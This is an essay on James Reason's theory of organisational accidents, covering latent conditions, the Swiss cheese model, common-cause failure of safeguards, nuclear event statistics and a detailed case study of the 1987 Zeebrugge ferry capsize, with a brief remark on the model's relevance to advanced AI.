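# Latent conditions and active failures in major accidents, and what they teach about high-consequence technologies

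## Two kinds of accident and the terms needed

An organisational accident, such as a refinery explosion, is a rare and severe accident in a well-defended system, with causes that involve many people at several levels of an organisation. Safety researchers contrast it with an individual accident, such as a worker's fall from a ladder, in which one person or a small group is often both the cause and the victim. The British psychologist James Reason (1938–2025), the best-known theorist of organisational accidents, argued that the errors of people at the controls rarely explain such a disaster by themselves, and that investigators should look for weaknesses that designers, managers, maintenance staff and regulators left in the system long before. Australian investigators were the first to use his model in an aviation inquiry, into a near collision at Sydney Airport in 1991, a former colleague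 of theirs recalls in *This man may have saved your life*, Flight Safety Australia's obituary of Reason. Hospitals adopted the model later.

### Individual and organisational accidents

A worker on a ladder leans too far and falls. The hazard was plainly visible, and almost the only protections were a sound ladder and some care. The fall may kill the worker, but it injures nobody else, except perhaps a colleague underneath. The full explanation might be only that the ladder was too short and the worker was in a hurry.

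A refinery contains its flammable liquids with vessels, pipes, gauges, alarms, relief valves, automatic shutdowns, written procedures and trained operators. A single slip by an operator is unlikely to defeat all of these safeguards. When an explosion happens, several of them have usually failed together. The dead may include people who had no part in the operation, and the causes include decisions about maintenance budgets, design and staffing, some of them made years earlier.

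Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, treated defences as perhaps the most critical difference between individual and organisational accidents. Individual accidents happen where hazards are close to people and defences are few or absent. Organisational accidents happen in systems with many layers of protection, of different kinds and with some duplication. Some defences are hard, such as automatic controls, warning systems and physical barriers. Others are soft, a mixture of "paper and people": rules, training, drills and the operators themselves.

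Most of the other contrasts follow from this. A system that can withstand almost any single failure will seldom have a major accident. Individual accidents are more frequent, and the person involved often gets the blame, as Reason (1997) also notes in *Managing the risks of organizational accidents*. More people contribute to an organisational accident, because several things have to go wrong and different departments look after them. Reason also saw a difference in history. Falls have changed little in nature over the years, whereas organisational accidents came with technologies that changed the relation between people and the systems they run.

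To tell the two kinds of accident apart, the number of separate safeguards that had to fail before anyone came to harm is more useful than severity or cause. A fall that kills a refinery worker is still an individual accident. Causes can also overlap. A firm that buys cheap ladders and sets tight deadlines makes a fall more likely, and Reason (2016) accepted in *Organizational Accidents Revisited* that the two kinds of accident have some causes in common. By the safeguards test, one refinery can have accidents of both kinds, and a good record on falls need not mean that its safeguards against an explosion are sound.

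Strong defences can also make a hazard easier to forget. Miners and builders can see what might kill them and are usually wary of it. A control room operator may work for years without seeing either the hazard or a serious accident, which, as Reason observed, makes it very easy not to be afraid. He borrowed the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". People must make constant adjustments to keep a plant stable, but everyone notices only that nothing happened, and can easily conclude that nothing will happen if they carry on as before.

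### Failures, triggers and defences

An active failure is an error or rule violation with an immediate adverse effect, usually by someone operating the system, such as a pilot, a train driver or a nurse (Reason, 1990, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*). Reason defined an error as a planned action that fails to achieve its purpose because of something other than chance. In the early 1970s, for example, he was making tea while a hungry cat howled at the kitchen door, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his work, traces his interest in error to this mistake. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule, though the motive may be only habit or a need to work around unsuitable equipment.

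A latent condition is a weakness that design, management, maintenance or regulation has left in a system. It lies dormant until other factors combine with it. Faulty wiring, for example, does no harm until somebody plugs in a machine and starts a fire. Latent conditions differ from active failures in how long the harm takes to appear, not in how serious the fault is.

Reason found an example in the Victorian Royal Navy. Between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, Britain was at peace with the other major powers. Steam was replacing sail, so crews no longer had sails to mend, and officers kept them busy with polishing. A gleaming ship became the main way to win promotion. Sailors took armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they shone and no longer kept out water. A ship in that state could cruise for years in peacetime before the damaged doors caused any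 harm.

A local trigger is the error, technical fault or unusual circumstance that turns latent conditions into an accident. In the wiring example, the trigger is the act of plugging in the machine. That example comes from NHS Wales' *Reason's Swiss Cheese Safety Model Toolkit*, which describes the trigger as an active failure. This description does not fit the example, since plugging in a machine is not an error. It is also narrower than Reason's own usage, which also included unusual states of the system, such as the cold on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.

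Defence in depth means using several successive safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Surgeons rely on it to avoid operating on the wrong side of the body. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists some of these safeguards: a convention for marking left and right on X-ray images, the surgeon's signature on the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second check of that mark and the medical record in the operating room.

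The weak point of any such arrangement is common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, and each fails to sound in one fire out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, both alarms stay silent in one fire out of ten thousand. Now suppose both alarms also share a power circuit that is dead in one fire out of a thousand. Both then stay silent about eleven times as often, and a third alarm on the same circuit would hardly help.

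Reason argued that the safeguards in a large organisation are so widely scattered that only something equally widespread can weaken them all. He proposed that safety culture, the shared values and beliefs that shape how an organisation's members deal with risk, can do this. A poor culture encourages errors and violations and leaves more lasting gaps in the defences. He thought its worst effect was that people learn to live with gaps they already know about. For example, shortly before the British bank Barings collapsed, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the accounts of their Singapore trading office. The group treasurer later said there was "always something else more pressing" than balancing the books.

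Reason also claimed that only culture can affect every layer, which seems too strong. A shared power supply, an overstretched maintenance crew or a single program used throughout a plant can disable several safeguards at once, even where the culture is excellent.

### From "latent failure" to "latent condition"

In 1990 Reason still used the term "latent failures" and attributed them mainly to errors by senior decision makers. He later changed the term to "latent conditions" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who helped him develop the model. Wreathall advised the change because a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error, according to Larouzee and Le Coze, who cite a 2014 interview with him.

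Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article for doctors, wrote that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, show what he meant. AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)* describes a nurse's mistake in programming a pump as the active failure, and the hospital's use of several types of pump, which makes such mistakes more likely, as the latent condition. Suppose that each ward bought the best pump available when it needed one. Every purchase was sensible, so it would be odd to say that somebody had failed, but a nurse who moves between wards has to remember several keypads.

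The change matters for how people investigate accidents. Investigators who look for latent failures may simply blame managers where their predecessors blamed operators. If they look for latent conditions, they can ask how a reasonable decision came to have a dangerous effect and why nobody noticed. The newer term has a drawback, because almost every decision about money, staff or equipment leaves some weakness, so a determined investigator will always find latent conditions after an accident. Finding them explains little unless the investigator can show how they made that accident more likely.

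### The disasters of the 1980s

A run of disasters within three years made the subject pressing. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, and a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded that April. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, and in November a fire swept through King's Cross Underground station in London. Reason noted that most of the systems involved in recent disasters had elaborate safety devices, and that many of the root causes had been present long before anyone could have recognised an emergency.

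Investigators had usually focused on the people nearest to the accident. Reason explained why this was attractive. Blaming a person is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, and people seem free to choose between safe and unsafe behaviour. Managers also benefit from separating an individual's act from the institution's responsibility, and doing so is legally convenient, at least in Britain.

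In Britain, Mr Justice Sheen's 1987 report on the Zeebrugge disaster and Desmond Fennell's 1988 report on the King's Cross fire broke with the habit. In Reason's summary, both concluded that front-line staff had inherited defects that others had created through poor design, conflicting goals, defective organisation and bad management decisions. In his book *Human Error*, quoted by Flight Safety Australia, he described the operators' part as "adding the final garnish to a lethal brew". He later cited King's Cross, in *Error Enforcing Conditions*, as an exception to the usual combination of active failures and latent conditions, and added that latent conditions alone can sometimes breach the defences.

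Some figures from nuclear power suggested the same thing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total.

That 8% seems to come from a single category, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems (16% of 52% is about 8%). Deficient procedures and documentation (43%) and lack of knowledge or training (18%) were separate categories, which Reason apparently attributed to the organisation or to maintenance. So if an operator turned the wrong valve because the manual was unclear, the mistake would not count towards the operators' share. The figures are decent evidence that mistakes at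 the controls tend to have earlier causes, but weaker evidence about disasters, because none of the 180 events was an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

### Three questions about major accidents

Researchers still disagree about what causes organisational accidents. James Reason attributed them to latent conditions combining with local triggers, while the sociologist Charles Perrow held that some complex systems will produce accidents however well people run them.

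Small incidents may not forecast large ones, because the safeguards that prevent a fall may have little to do with those that prevent an explosion. Many managers have assumed otherwise and used counts of minor injuries as a measure of overall safety.

Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee every local trigger of an accident, but he believed that people with enough access to a system and enough knowledge of it could find its latent conditions in advance. He conceded that his idea would fail if investigators could recognise those conditions only in hindsight. Whether he was right matters greatly to the developers and regulators of a young technology such as advanced AI, because they have little history of major accidents to learn from.

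## Reason's model of the organisational accident

Reason published his theory of organisational accidents in a Royal Society journal in 1990 and kept revising it for a decade. Most people now know it from a drawing of Swiss cheese slices with their holes lined up, which he used in a 2000 article for doctors. The drawing is memorable but omits most of the original argument about how managers' decisions lead to workers' mistakes.

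### Pathogens in the system

Reason studied medicine for two years before he turned to psychology, and Larouzee and Le Coze trace the central comparison of his theory to that time. A person can carry a pathogen without falling ill until stress, a poison or some other outside factor combines with it. In the 1990 paper, Reason suggested that latent failures, as he still called latent conditions, lie in a technical system in much the same way. He drew five general assumptions from the comparison:

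1. The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely it is that some set of them will meet the local triggers needed for an accident.
2. Systems that are complex, hard to understand and tightly coupled (so that trouble in one part quickly affects others) contain more pathogens. Simpler systems probably need fewer pathogens for an accident, because they have fewer defences.
3. The higher a person's position in an organisation, the more opportunity he or she has to create pathogens.
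4. People can assess pathogens in advance, although they cannot foresee every local trigger.
5. Safety specialists should therefore spend more effort on finding and removing pathogens, and less on preventing active failures.

The last of these is a recommendation, and it assumes that people can find pathogens before an accident. The assumption that complex systems have more pathogens and simple systems have less protection is hard to test, because it does not predict which will have more accidents. Pathogens are also hard to count. One auditor might record "poor maintenance" as a single pathogen where another lists forty overdue repairs, so the same plant could seem either safe or very unsafe.

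Reason admitted that the comparison was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were too vague. He worried about its resemblance to the theory of accident proneness, which held that certain people have a lasting tendency to cause accidents. That theory lost support when researchers found that the group of people with the most accidents kept changing. For his comparison to avoid the same fate, Reason needed general signs of a system's health, comparable to blood pressure or a white cell count, and evidence from many kinds of system that those with worse readings had more accidents. In 1990 he described the search for such signs as a major challenge still facing researchers.

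### From a decision to a mistake

John Wreathall helped Reason to describe what a healthy organisation needs before asking what could go wrong in it. They divided any productive system into five elements. Decision makers, who include the system's designers and senior executives, set goals and allocate money, equipment, people and time. Line managers carry out the strategy in departments such as training, maintenance and operations. Production also needs preconditions such as reliable equipment and skilled, alert workers. The fourth element is the productive activities themselves, and the fifth is the defences that protect people and property from the hazards of the work.

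Suppose an airline's executives freeze recruitment to save money. The maintenance manager lengthens shifts to cover the vacancies, and the training department shortens its course so that new technicians can start sooner. The technicians who service aircraft at night are now tired, and some have never done the job unsupervised. One technician forgets to tighten the bolts on a panel. A second technician would normally inspect the work, but the airline has stopped these inspections at night because it is short of staff.

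The recruitment freeze made the mistake more likely and also removed the inspection that would have caught it. Reason made this distinction explicit in 2000, when he wrote that latent conditions can provoke errors in the workplace and can also leave long-lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as unworkable procedures and alarms that nobody trusts.

A failure at one level can have several effects at the next, and the same effect can have several causes. Poor training, for example, can lead to a high workload, time pressure or ignorance of hazards, and time pressure can also come from bad scheduling or inadequate procedures. An investigator therefore cannot infer from a hurried mistake which department was at fault, and a manager who cuts a training course cannot predict which mistakes will follow.

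To explain what managers should do about this, Reason used a distinction between types and tokens that the psychologist Patrick Hudson had first applied to accidents. A type is a general kind of failure, and a token is a particular instance of it. Deficient training is a type, and a technician's ignorance of one inspection rule is a token of it. That ignorance is also a type, whose tokens are the separate mistakes it causes. If the airline retrains the technician who forgot the bolts, it deals with one token, but other tired technicians will still make different mistakes. Reason called this approach "tokenism". In 2000 he compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming no matter how many are swatted, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

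The advice is sound as a general preference but not as a strict rule. A hospital can fit its gas outlets with connectors of different shapes, so that even an exhausted nurse cannot attach an oxygen hose to the wrong one. The connectors prevent only one kind of mistake, but they do so very reliably and cost less than curing exhaustion. Reason accepted that some unsafe acts, such as failing to wear safety equipment, were predictable enough to justify a targeted programme. He also wanted defences against the many unsafe acts that would still happen after managers had improved working conditions.

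The boundary between a latent condition and an active failure can be hard to draw. At Chernobyl, as Reason noted in 1990, the plan for an electrical test required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system. Later, as the reactor became unstable, the operators improvised and disabled its remaining defences. Reason then presented the accident as an example of people disabling defences to pursue goals that seemed sensible at the time. In 2000 he used it to illustrate active failures, and wrote that the operators had wrongly violated procedures. Both descriptions can be true, but the later one omits that the test plan required the operators to switch off the cooling system.

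### Why production tends to win

Reason argued that production and safety are compatible in the long run but compete for money and staff in the short run, when production usually takes priority. This is partly because a manager who buys a faster machine can be fairly sure how much it will produce, whereas chance plays such a large part in accidents that nobody can be sure what a safety measure will achieve.

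Feedback is another cause. Managers get quick, clear feedback about production, and good results encourage them to carry on, but feedback about safety is mostly negative, irregular and often misleading. Suppose a plant has a one in a thousand chance of an explosion each year, and an expensive programme would halve it. Over ten years, about 99% of managers who refused to pay for the programme would see no explosion, compared with 99.5% of those who paid. Almost all managers in both groups could conclude from experience that they had chosen well.

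Even a bad safety record may not change managers' minds. They can blame it on careless operators and reassure themselves by listing the safety devices and procedures they have already introduced. Reason found these reactions understandable, but he thought they kept managers from finding effective remedies and led to further bad decisions.

To correct the imbalance, Reason described four feedback loops through which managers could learn about safety. Loop 1 consists of reports of accidents and injuries. Most organisations have it, but managers receive the information only after the harm. Loop 2 consists of audits of unsafe acts, such as checks on how often workers ignore a procedure. The results usually reach only supervisors and others at the lower levels. Through loops 3 and 4, managers would learn about latent failures before these led to unsafe acts. Reason said that organisations rarely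 had these two loops, and his main practical proposal was to establish them.

Reason cited research by Urban Kjellén from 1983 as evidence for the value of safety information. Among companies matched on other variables, an effective safety information system was the second-best way to tell safe companies from unsafe ones, after senior managers' concern with safety. This does not show that the information made the companies safer, since managers who care about safety are also more likely to collect information about it.

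Information also has to lead to action. Reason borrowed Ron Westrum's classification of how organisations respond to bad news about safety. Some deny the problem by punishing the person who reported it or disputing the report. Some repair it locally by disciplining one operator or modifying one machine. Others treat it as a sign of a wider problem and reform the whole system. In the airline example, retraining one technician would be a repair, while asking whether the recruitment freeze had weakened other inspections would begin a reform.

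### Did operators cause only 8% of the problems?

The main numerical evidence in the 1990 paper came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The 8% of root causes that Reason attributed to operators seems to include only failures to follow procedures. He also reported that at least 92% of all the causes were "man-made", but this is less impressive than it sounds because the figure includes defects in design and manufacturing, and people design and manufacture everything in a power station.

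The 8% could easily be too low. None of the categories of human performance problem that Reason listed was for inattention, so it is unclear where INPO counted an operator who knew the procedure but pressed the wrong button. Operators also make mistakes through miscommunication and inadequate knowledge or training. If every problem in those categories counted as an operator's error, the total would rise to about 21%. That would be too high, because maintenance workers and engineers have the same problems. Maintenance workers also break procedures, so even the original 8% may include errors by people who never worked at the controls.

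A study of the Fast Flux Test Facility, a research reactor at Hanford in Washington State, provides a partial check. *FFTF Event Fact Sheet Root Cause Analysis Calendar Year 1985 through 1988* (Griffin, 1988) describes how a group of staff reviewed 283 events there. They had read INPO's studies, including the one Reason used, and complained that INPO had not sufficiently documented its methods. Working in pairs with a detailed checklist, they assigned each event as many causes as they thought necessary and identified 563 causes in total.

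Lack of attention or concentration accounted for 13.9% of these causes, well above 8% even without counting any deliberate breaches of procedure. But weaknesses in management accounted for 22.7% and inadequate design for 17.8%, which supports Reason's view that the larger problems lay elsewhere. The events were generally minor, and the inattentive people were not always operators.

Griffin also mentioned a reason to distrust causes that plants report themselves. Staff who filled in the reactor's ordinary event form faced penalties for naming personnel error as a cause. The reviewers faced no penalties and named personnel error whenever it had played any part. INPO also worked from event reports, so similar reluctance may have lowered its count of mistakes, although there is no direct evidence of this.

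More serious events support Reason's model more strongly. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002) covered 37 events, nearly all from 1992 to 1997, that had significantly raised the risk of damage to a reactor core. It identified 270 human errors. Latent errors were present in every event and outnumbered active errors four to one. Errors in design or design changes contributed to 81% of the events and errors in maintenance to 76%. In 41% of the events, the plant had failed to respond to a known problem, a negative trend or a warning from the industry.

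But the analysts defined latent errors by their timing, as errors made before the event began, and some of these were operators' errors. In April 1983, for example, an operator at the Turkey Point plant in Florida meant to close the steam valves to one part of the emergency water supply but closed the valves to the pumps that were available, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For five days, people who checked the valves failed to notice. The slip was an active failure when the operator made it, and it then remained in the plant as a latent condition. The ratio of four to one is therefore of little use in dividing responsibility between operators and managers.

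The choice of events also affected the result. The analysts began with 48 events and dropped 11 in which human performance played no role. They also deliberately ignored what people did well, although operating crews brought all 37 remaining events to a safe end.

All these counts depend on how far back the investigators looked, since looking further back turns up more latent conditions but no more mistakes at the controls. Reason's figure is probably too low and certainly too precise. His broader claim does not depend on it, because mistakes at the controls make up well under half of the causes in all three studies.

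### From a pub napkin to Swiss cheese

Reason and Wreathall met in 1981 at a conference on human error, one of several that followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1987 Wreathall was staying with Reason, who was struggling with his book *Human Error*. Larouzee and Le Coze recount that the two men sketched the first version of the model on a paper napkin in a pub one evening. Wreathall, a nuclear engineer used to defence in depth, drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes.

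In the versions Reason published in 1990, the planes stood for the five elements of production, and only the last represented defences. A hole in the plane for line management might be a poor training programme. The sequence ran from senior managers' decisions through the workplace to an unsafe act, and then through the defences to an accident.

This sequence could not represent an accident in which nobody at the front line had made a mistake. The text of the 1990 paper mentioned latent failures in the defences themselves, but the diagram had no separate path for them. Reason read more accident reports, including those on the Challenger disaster, and in a 1993 version he added a path that led directly from management decisions to weakened defences. The change matters because investigators might otherwise feel obliged to find a worker who had done something wrong.

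Two more versions of the model followed. The first, from 1995, ran from top to bottom and had arrows in both directions to represent feedback, but Reason soon abandoned it. The second, in his 1997 book, reduced an accident to hazards, defences and losses, with the organisational and workplace causes underneath. Reason argued in the book that most effective remedies for human error concern the conditions in which people work, and so belong more to technical managers and regulators than to psychologists. He also warned that investigators might now be going too far in searching for causes remote from the accident.

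Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in the early 1990s, came up with the Swiss cheese comparison, inspired by the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings. He and Reason made some use of it in a 1995 book on aviation that they wrote with two colleagues. Reason chose it for his 2000 article because doctors knew less about human factors than engineers or pilots did. The image seems to have been popular already. Five weeks after the article appeared, Westrum told a US government committee about a conference at which six speakers in a row had shown Swiss cheese diagrams. Perneger (2005) quotes his testimony in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*.

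In the new drawing, every slice was a defence, and an arrow from hazards to losses passed through a hole in each one. Reason explained in the text that the holes continually open, close and move, unlike those in real cheese. A hole could come from an active failure or a latent condition, but the drawing did not distinguish between the two. It also did not show that a single decision could open holes in several slices.

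Perneger gave the unlabelled drawing to health professionals who regularly used the model and felt comfortable with it, and many misread it. Most understood that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only about half knew that the arrow led to an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer.

Critics have also called the model linear or untestable, but the more immediate problem for people who wanted to use it was recognising a hole in a real organisation. Tripod, a project that Shell funded in the second half of the 1980s, aimed to find such holes before an accident. Willem Wagenaar of Leiden University, whom Shell had hired, invited Reason to join. The team defined a set of general failure types that a company could use as indicators of its condition, to try to provide the information about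 latent failures that most organisations lacked.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000 for the US aviation authorities, gives investigators categories for the causes of an accident. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe its four levels as unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, supervisory factors and organisational influences. These levels resemble the planes in Reason's 1990 version of the model more than the slices in his 2000 version, so two people who say they use Reason's model may mean different things by "layer".

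### Why safeguards fail together

A contributor to a National Academies volume pointed out that Reason never formally worked out the statistics of his Swiss cheese model. An invented example shows why they matter. Suppose a chemical plant has four safeguards against a dangerous release. Under normal conditions, each fails 10% of the time, but for 5% of the time the maintenance department is badly understaffed and each fails half the time. Within each of these two situations, the safeguards fail independently of one another.

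An engineer who tested a single safeguard over several years would find that it failed 12% of the time on average (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50%). If the engineer assumed that the four safeguards failed independently, they would calculate the chance of all four failing together as 0.12⁴, or about 0.021%, which is roughly one occasion in 4,800.

The correct calculation treats the two situations separately. All four fail together 0.01% of the time under normal conditions (0.1⁴) and 6.25% of the time during understaffing (0.5⁴). The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 6.25%, or about 0.32%, which is roughly one occasion in 310 and about 16 times the engineer's estimate. Understaffing is present only 5% of the time but accounts for 97% of the joint failures.

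The plant could respond in several ways:

| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Four safeguards, as they are | 0.32% |
| A fifth safeguard of the same kind | 0.16% |
| A fifth safeguard that understaffing does not affect, and that always fails 10% of the time | 0.032% |
| Four safeguards, with the understaffing removed | 0.010% |

Adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind only halves the risk, whereas removing the understaffing cuts it by 97%. The plant would need five extra safeguards to achieve the same reduction. This is a good argument for Reason's advice to look for latent conditions, at least those that affect several defences at once. A latent condition that weakened only one of the four safeguards would matter much less.

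In the same example, adding a safeguard that does not depend on the maintenance department cuts the risk by 90%, even though it is no more reliable than the others on a normal day. This may be the better choice if managers cannot fully fix the understaffing, because halving the time the plant spends understaffed would reduce the risk by only about 48%. A fifth safeguard that depends on the department, as the existing ones do, would reduce it slightly more.

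The engineer could not have discovered the problem by testing the safeguards one at a time, because each test would correctly have shown a 12% failure rate but not whether the failures happened at the same time. Analysts of real plants can make the same mistake. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, models of nuclear risk generally treat component failures and human errors as independent. Yet in seven of the ten most important events in its 2002 review, several human errors had contributed to several of the failures that these models treat separately. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Identification of common cause initiators in IRS database* similarly warns that analysts often miss common causes that can both start an accident and disable the systems meant to control it, because they concentrate on individual occurrences.

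The assumption of independence failed completely at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. Unit 3 had two containment spray systems, which would spray water inside the reactor building after an accident to reduce the pressure. The plant's operators regarded the two as independent. In March 1984 they discovered that the manual valves on the pumps' outlets were locked shut, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984) reported. The valves had been shut for about 13 days, while the reactor ran at up to full power. Neither system could have sprayed any water during those days until someone unlocked the valves, however small the product of their individual failure rates.

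## Zeebrugge, 1987: a ferry sails with its doors open

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. It capsized 23 minutes later with about 460 passengers and a crew of 80 on board. The disaster killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), a summary from the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which Britain founded in 1989 as a result of the accident. Mr Justice Sheen's inquiry took evidence from the crew and went through years of memos at the ferry company, Townsend Thoresen. It reported within five months and could confirm only 188 of the deaths.

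### On the car deck and the bridge

The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was responsible for closing the bow doors. He had opened them when the ship arrived, helped to clean the car deck and gone to his cabin for a break. He was still asleep when the loudspeakers called the crew to their stations for departure. The bosun, probably the last man to leave the car deck, saw nothing to stop anyone closing the doors, but he left them open because closing them had never been part of his duties.

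Leslie Sabel, the officer in charge of loading the deck, was supposed to make sure the doors were secure. He told the inquiry that he had seen a man approaching whom he took for Stanley, but the court concluded that his memory was inaccurate. Sabel then went up to the bridge, where he was also stationed at departure. Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from there, and the bridge had no light to show their position. Nobody reported a problem, so he sailed at 18:05, five minutes late.

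The ship passed the harbour's outer wall at 18:24. As it gathered speed, the bow wave rose until water poured through the doorway and along the car deck.

A ferry of this kind has a car deck with no walls across or along it, so that lorries can drive on at one end and off at the other. When the ship tilts slightly, loose water on the deck runs to the lower side, and its weight tilts the ship further. Naval architects describe a ship's resistance to small tilts by its metacentric height. If this is positive, the ship returns upright. A layer of seawater that is free to move reduces it by approximately

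*lb*³ / 12*V*

where *l* and *b* are the length and width of the flooded area and *V* is the volume of water that the ship displaces.

If a ferry displaces 8,500 cubic metres and has a metacentric height of 2 metres, water covering an area of deck 100 metres long and 20 metres wide reduces that height by about 7.8 metres, and the ship can no longer stay upright. A watertight wall down the middle of the deck would halve the width of each flooded strip and cut the reduction to a quarter, just under 2 metres, so the ferry would barely remain stable. Such a wall could also trap water on one side, which is a danger in itself. The formula applies only to the first few degrees of heel. After that, the water collects on the lower side and has less room to move, so the ship may settle at a steep angle.

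The inquiry's reconstruction fits this well. The Herald lurched to port, perhaps as far as 30 degrees, and steadied as the water gathered there. But more water kept coming through the doors, and the ship rolled onto its side. Only the shallow seabed stopped it from sinking completely. Many of the victims were trapped inside in the dark and died of cold.

### Sorting the causes

Three active failures stand out. Stanley slept through the call, Sabel left the deck before anyone had closed the doors, and Lewry sailed without knowing whether they were closed. The inquiry found all three men guilty of serious negligence and suspended the two officers' certificates. In his summary, Reason describes the crew as merely inheriting other people's defects, so he blames them less than the inquiry did.

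Open doors alone would not necessarily have sunk the Herald. In October 1983 its sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, survived leaving Dover with its bow and stern doors open after its assistant bosun fell asleep. One difference at Zeebrugge was that the Herald's bow was about 0.8 metres lower in the water than its stern. The ship's designers had intended it for Calais, where vehicles could drive onto two decks at once. The ramp at Zeebrugge served one deck at a time and could not reach the upper one at the highest tides, so the crew pumped water into forward tanks to lower the bow. They had not emptied the tanks when the ship sailed.

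Reason called this bow-down trim a local trigger and attributed it to an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. The tide was a trigger, but the berth is better described as a latent condition, because it had been unsuitable for this ship since the company first sent the ship there.

The inquiry traced most of the other latent conditions to particular people or departments:

| Latent condition | Who created it, and when | Safeguard it weakened |
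|---|---|---|
| Undivided car deck | The designers, for a ship that entered service in 1980; the safety rules allowed it | The ship's ability to survive flooding |
| No door indicator on the bridge | The designers; managers then refused captains' requests in 1985 and 1986 | The captain's own check |
| Silence counted as readiness | The company, in its standing orders | Reports from the crew to the captain |
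| Loading officer needed in two places | The company, in its bridge procedures; a captain complained about the conflict in 1982 | The officer's check on the doors |
| One deck officer fewer than on the Calais route | Managers, when they set crews for the longer Zeebrugge crossing | The same check, by leaving fewer people to do it |
| Pressure to leave early | The company's operations manager at Zeebrugge, in August 1986 | The time available for any check |
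| Slow ballast pump | The designers; managers later rejected a faster pump, at £25,000, after a chief engineer raised the problem in 1984 | The height of the bow above the water |

The standing orders told heads of department to report anything that would make the ship unready for sea. If the captain heard nothing, he was to assume the ship was ready. This arrangement works only if the person who should report a problem is awake and knows about it. A captain on the bridge who hears nothing cannot tell whether the man responsible for the doors has closed them or is asleep in his cabin.

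The ship was supposed to have three safeguards against sailing with open doors: the assistant bosun, the loading officer and the captain. A company instruction of July 1984 required the loading officer to ensure that the doors were secure, but officers had come to treat this as a duty to see that somebody was at the controls, ready to close them. The captain relied on the loading officer, who relied on the assistant bosun, so in practice the ship had little more than one safeguard. If the assistant bosun was tired and overslept, the other two safeguards would probably fail too.

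Frequent changes of officers made such informal arrangements harder to rely on. Between late September 1986 and early January 1987, 36 deck officers served on the Herald, and its senior captain complained to managers that the ship badly needed a permanent team. The operations manager at Zeebrugge told staff to pressure the officers if loading was slow. "Sailing late out of Zeebrugge isn't on," he wrote, and he wanted ships to leave 15 minutes early. The inquiry thought the late departure on 6 March might have contributed to Sabel's decision to leave the deck.

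The company's refusal to fit indicator lights is the hardest of these decisions to defend. The captain of the Pride asked for them in June 1985, pointing out that a ship leaving port had very little time before it reached open sea. A manager replied, "Nice, but don't we already pay someone!" Company ships had already gone to sea with open doors by then, and the inquiry heard of at least five such occasions in all. Managers knew about some of them but did not warn the other captains. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster.

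### Rasmussen's account: drift towards a limit

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory, thought that a list of errors and defects did not adequately explain the capsize at Zeebrugge. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), he drew a tree of the decisions that led to it, with branches for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and vessel operation. People in different departments and firms had each tried to save money or time in their own work, and none of them could easily see how their choices would combine with everyone else's.

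He explained the process with three boundaries on how people can work. The business fails financially beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident. Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier methods to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

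This can happen without anyone choosing danger. Instructions always leave some freedom in how to do a job, and people try small variations as conditions change. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Pressure from managers and the wish to save effort favour some variations over others, so they add up to a steady drift, which he called migration.

A loading officer who stayed on the car deck until the doors had closed would reach the bridge late or delay the ship. One who left as soon as he saw somebody at the controls would save several minutes, without harm as long as that person closed the doors. Rasmussen argued that defence in depth encourages this kind of decay, since breaching one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold. It also means that nobody can judge the safety of a shortcut by looking only at their own work. Sabel's shortcut,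 for example, was fairly safe only when Stanley was awake to close the doors.

Migration can explain why several holes in Reason's drawing would grow over the same period, which the drawing itself does not explain. Competition puts pressure on every department at once, so safeguards can weaken together even if no single manager is responsible for them all. Migration also implies that an organisation will slip back after a safety campaign. Rasmussen thought such campaigns work only while they continue, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops.

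His description fits some of the evidence from Zeebrugge better than the rest. The decisions about crewing, the berth and the timetable look like ordinary economies whose combined effect was hard to see. But several captains saw the danger from open doors and described it to the managers who could have reduced it. Those managers had the information about another department but did not take it seriously.

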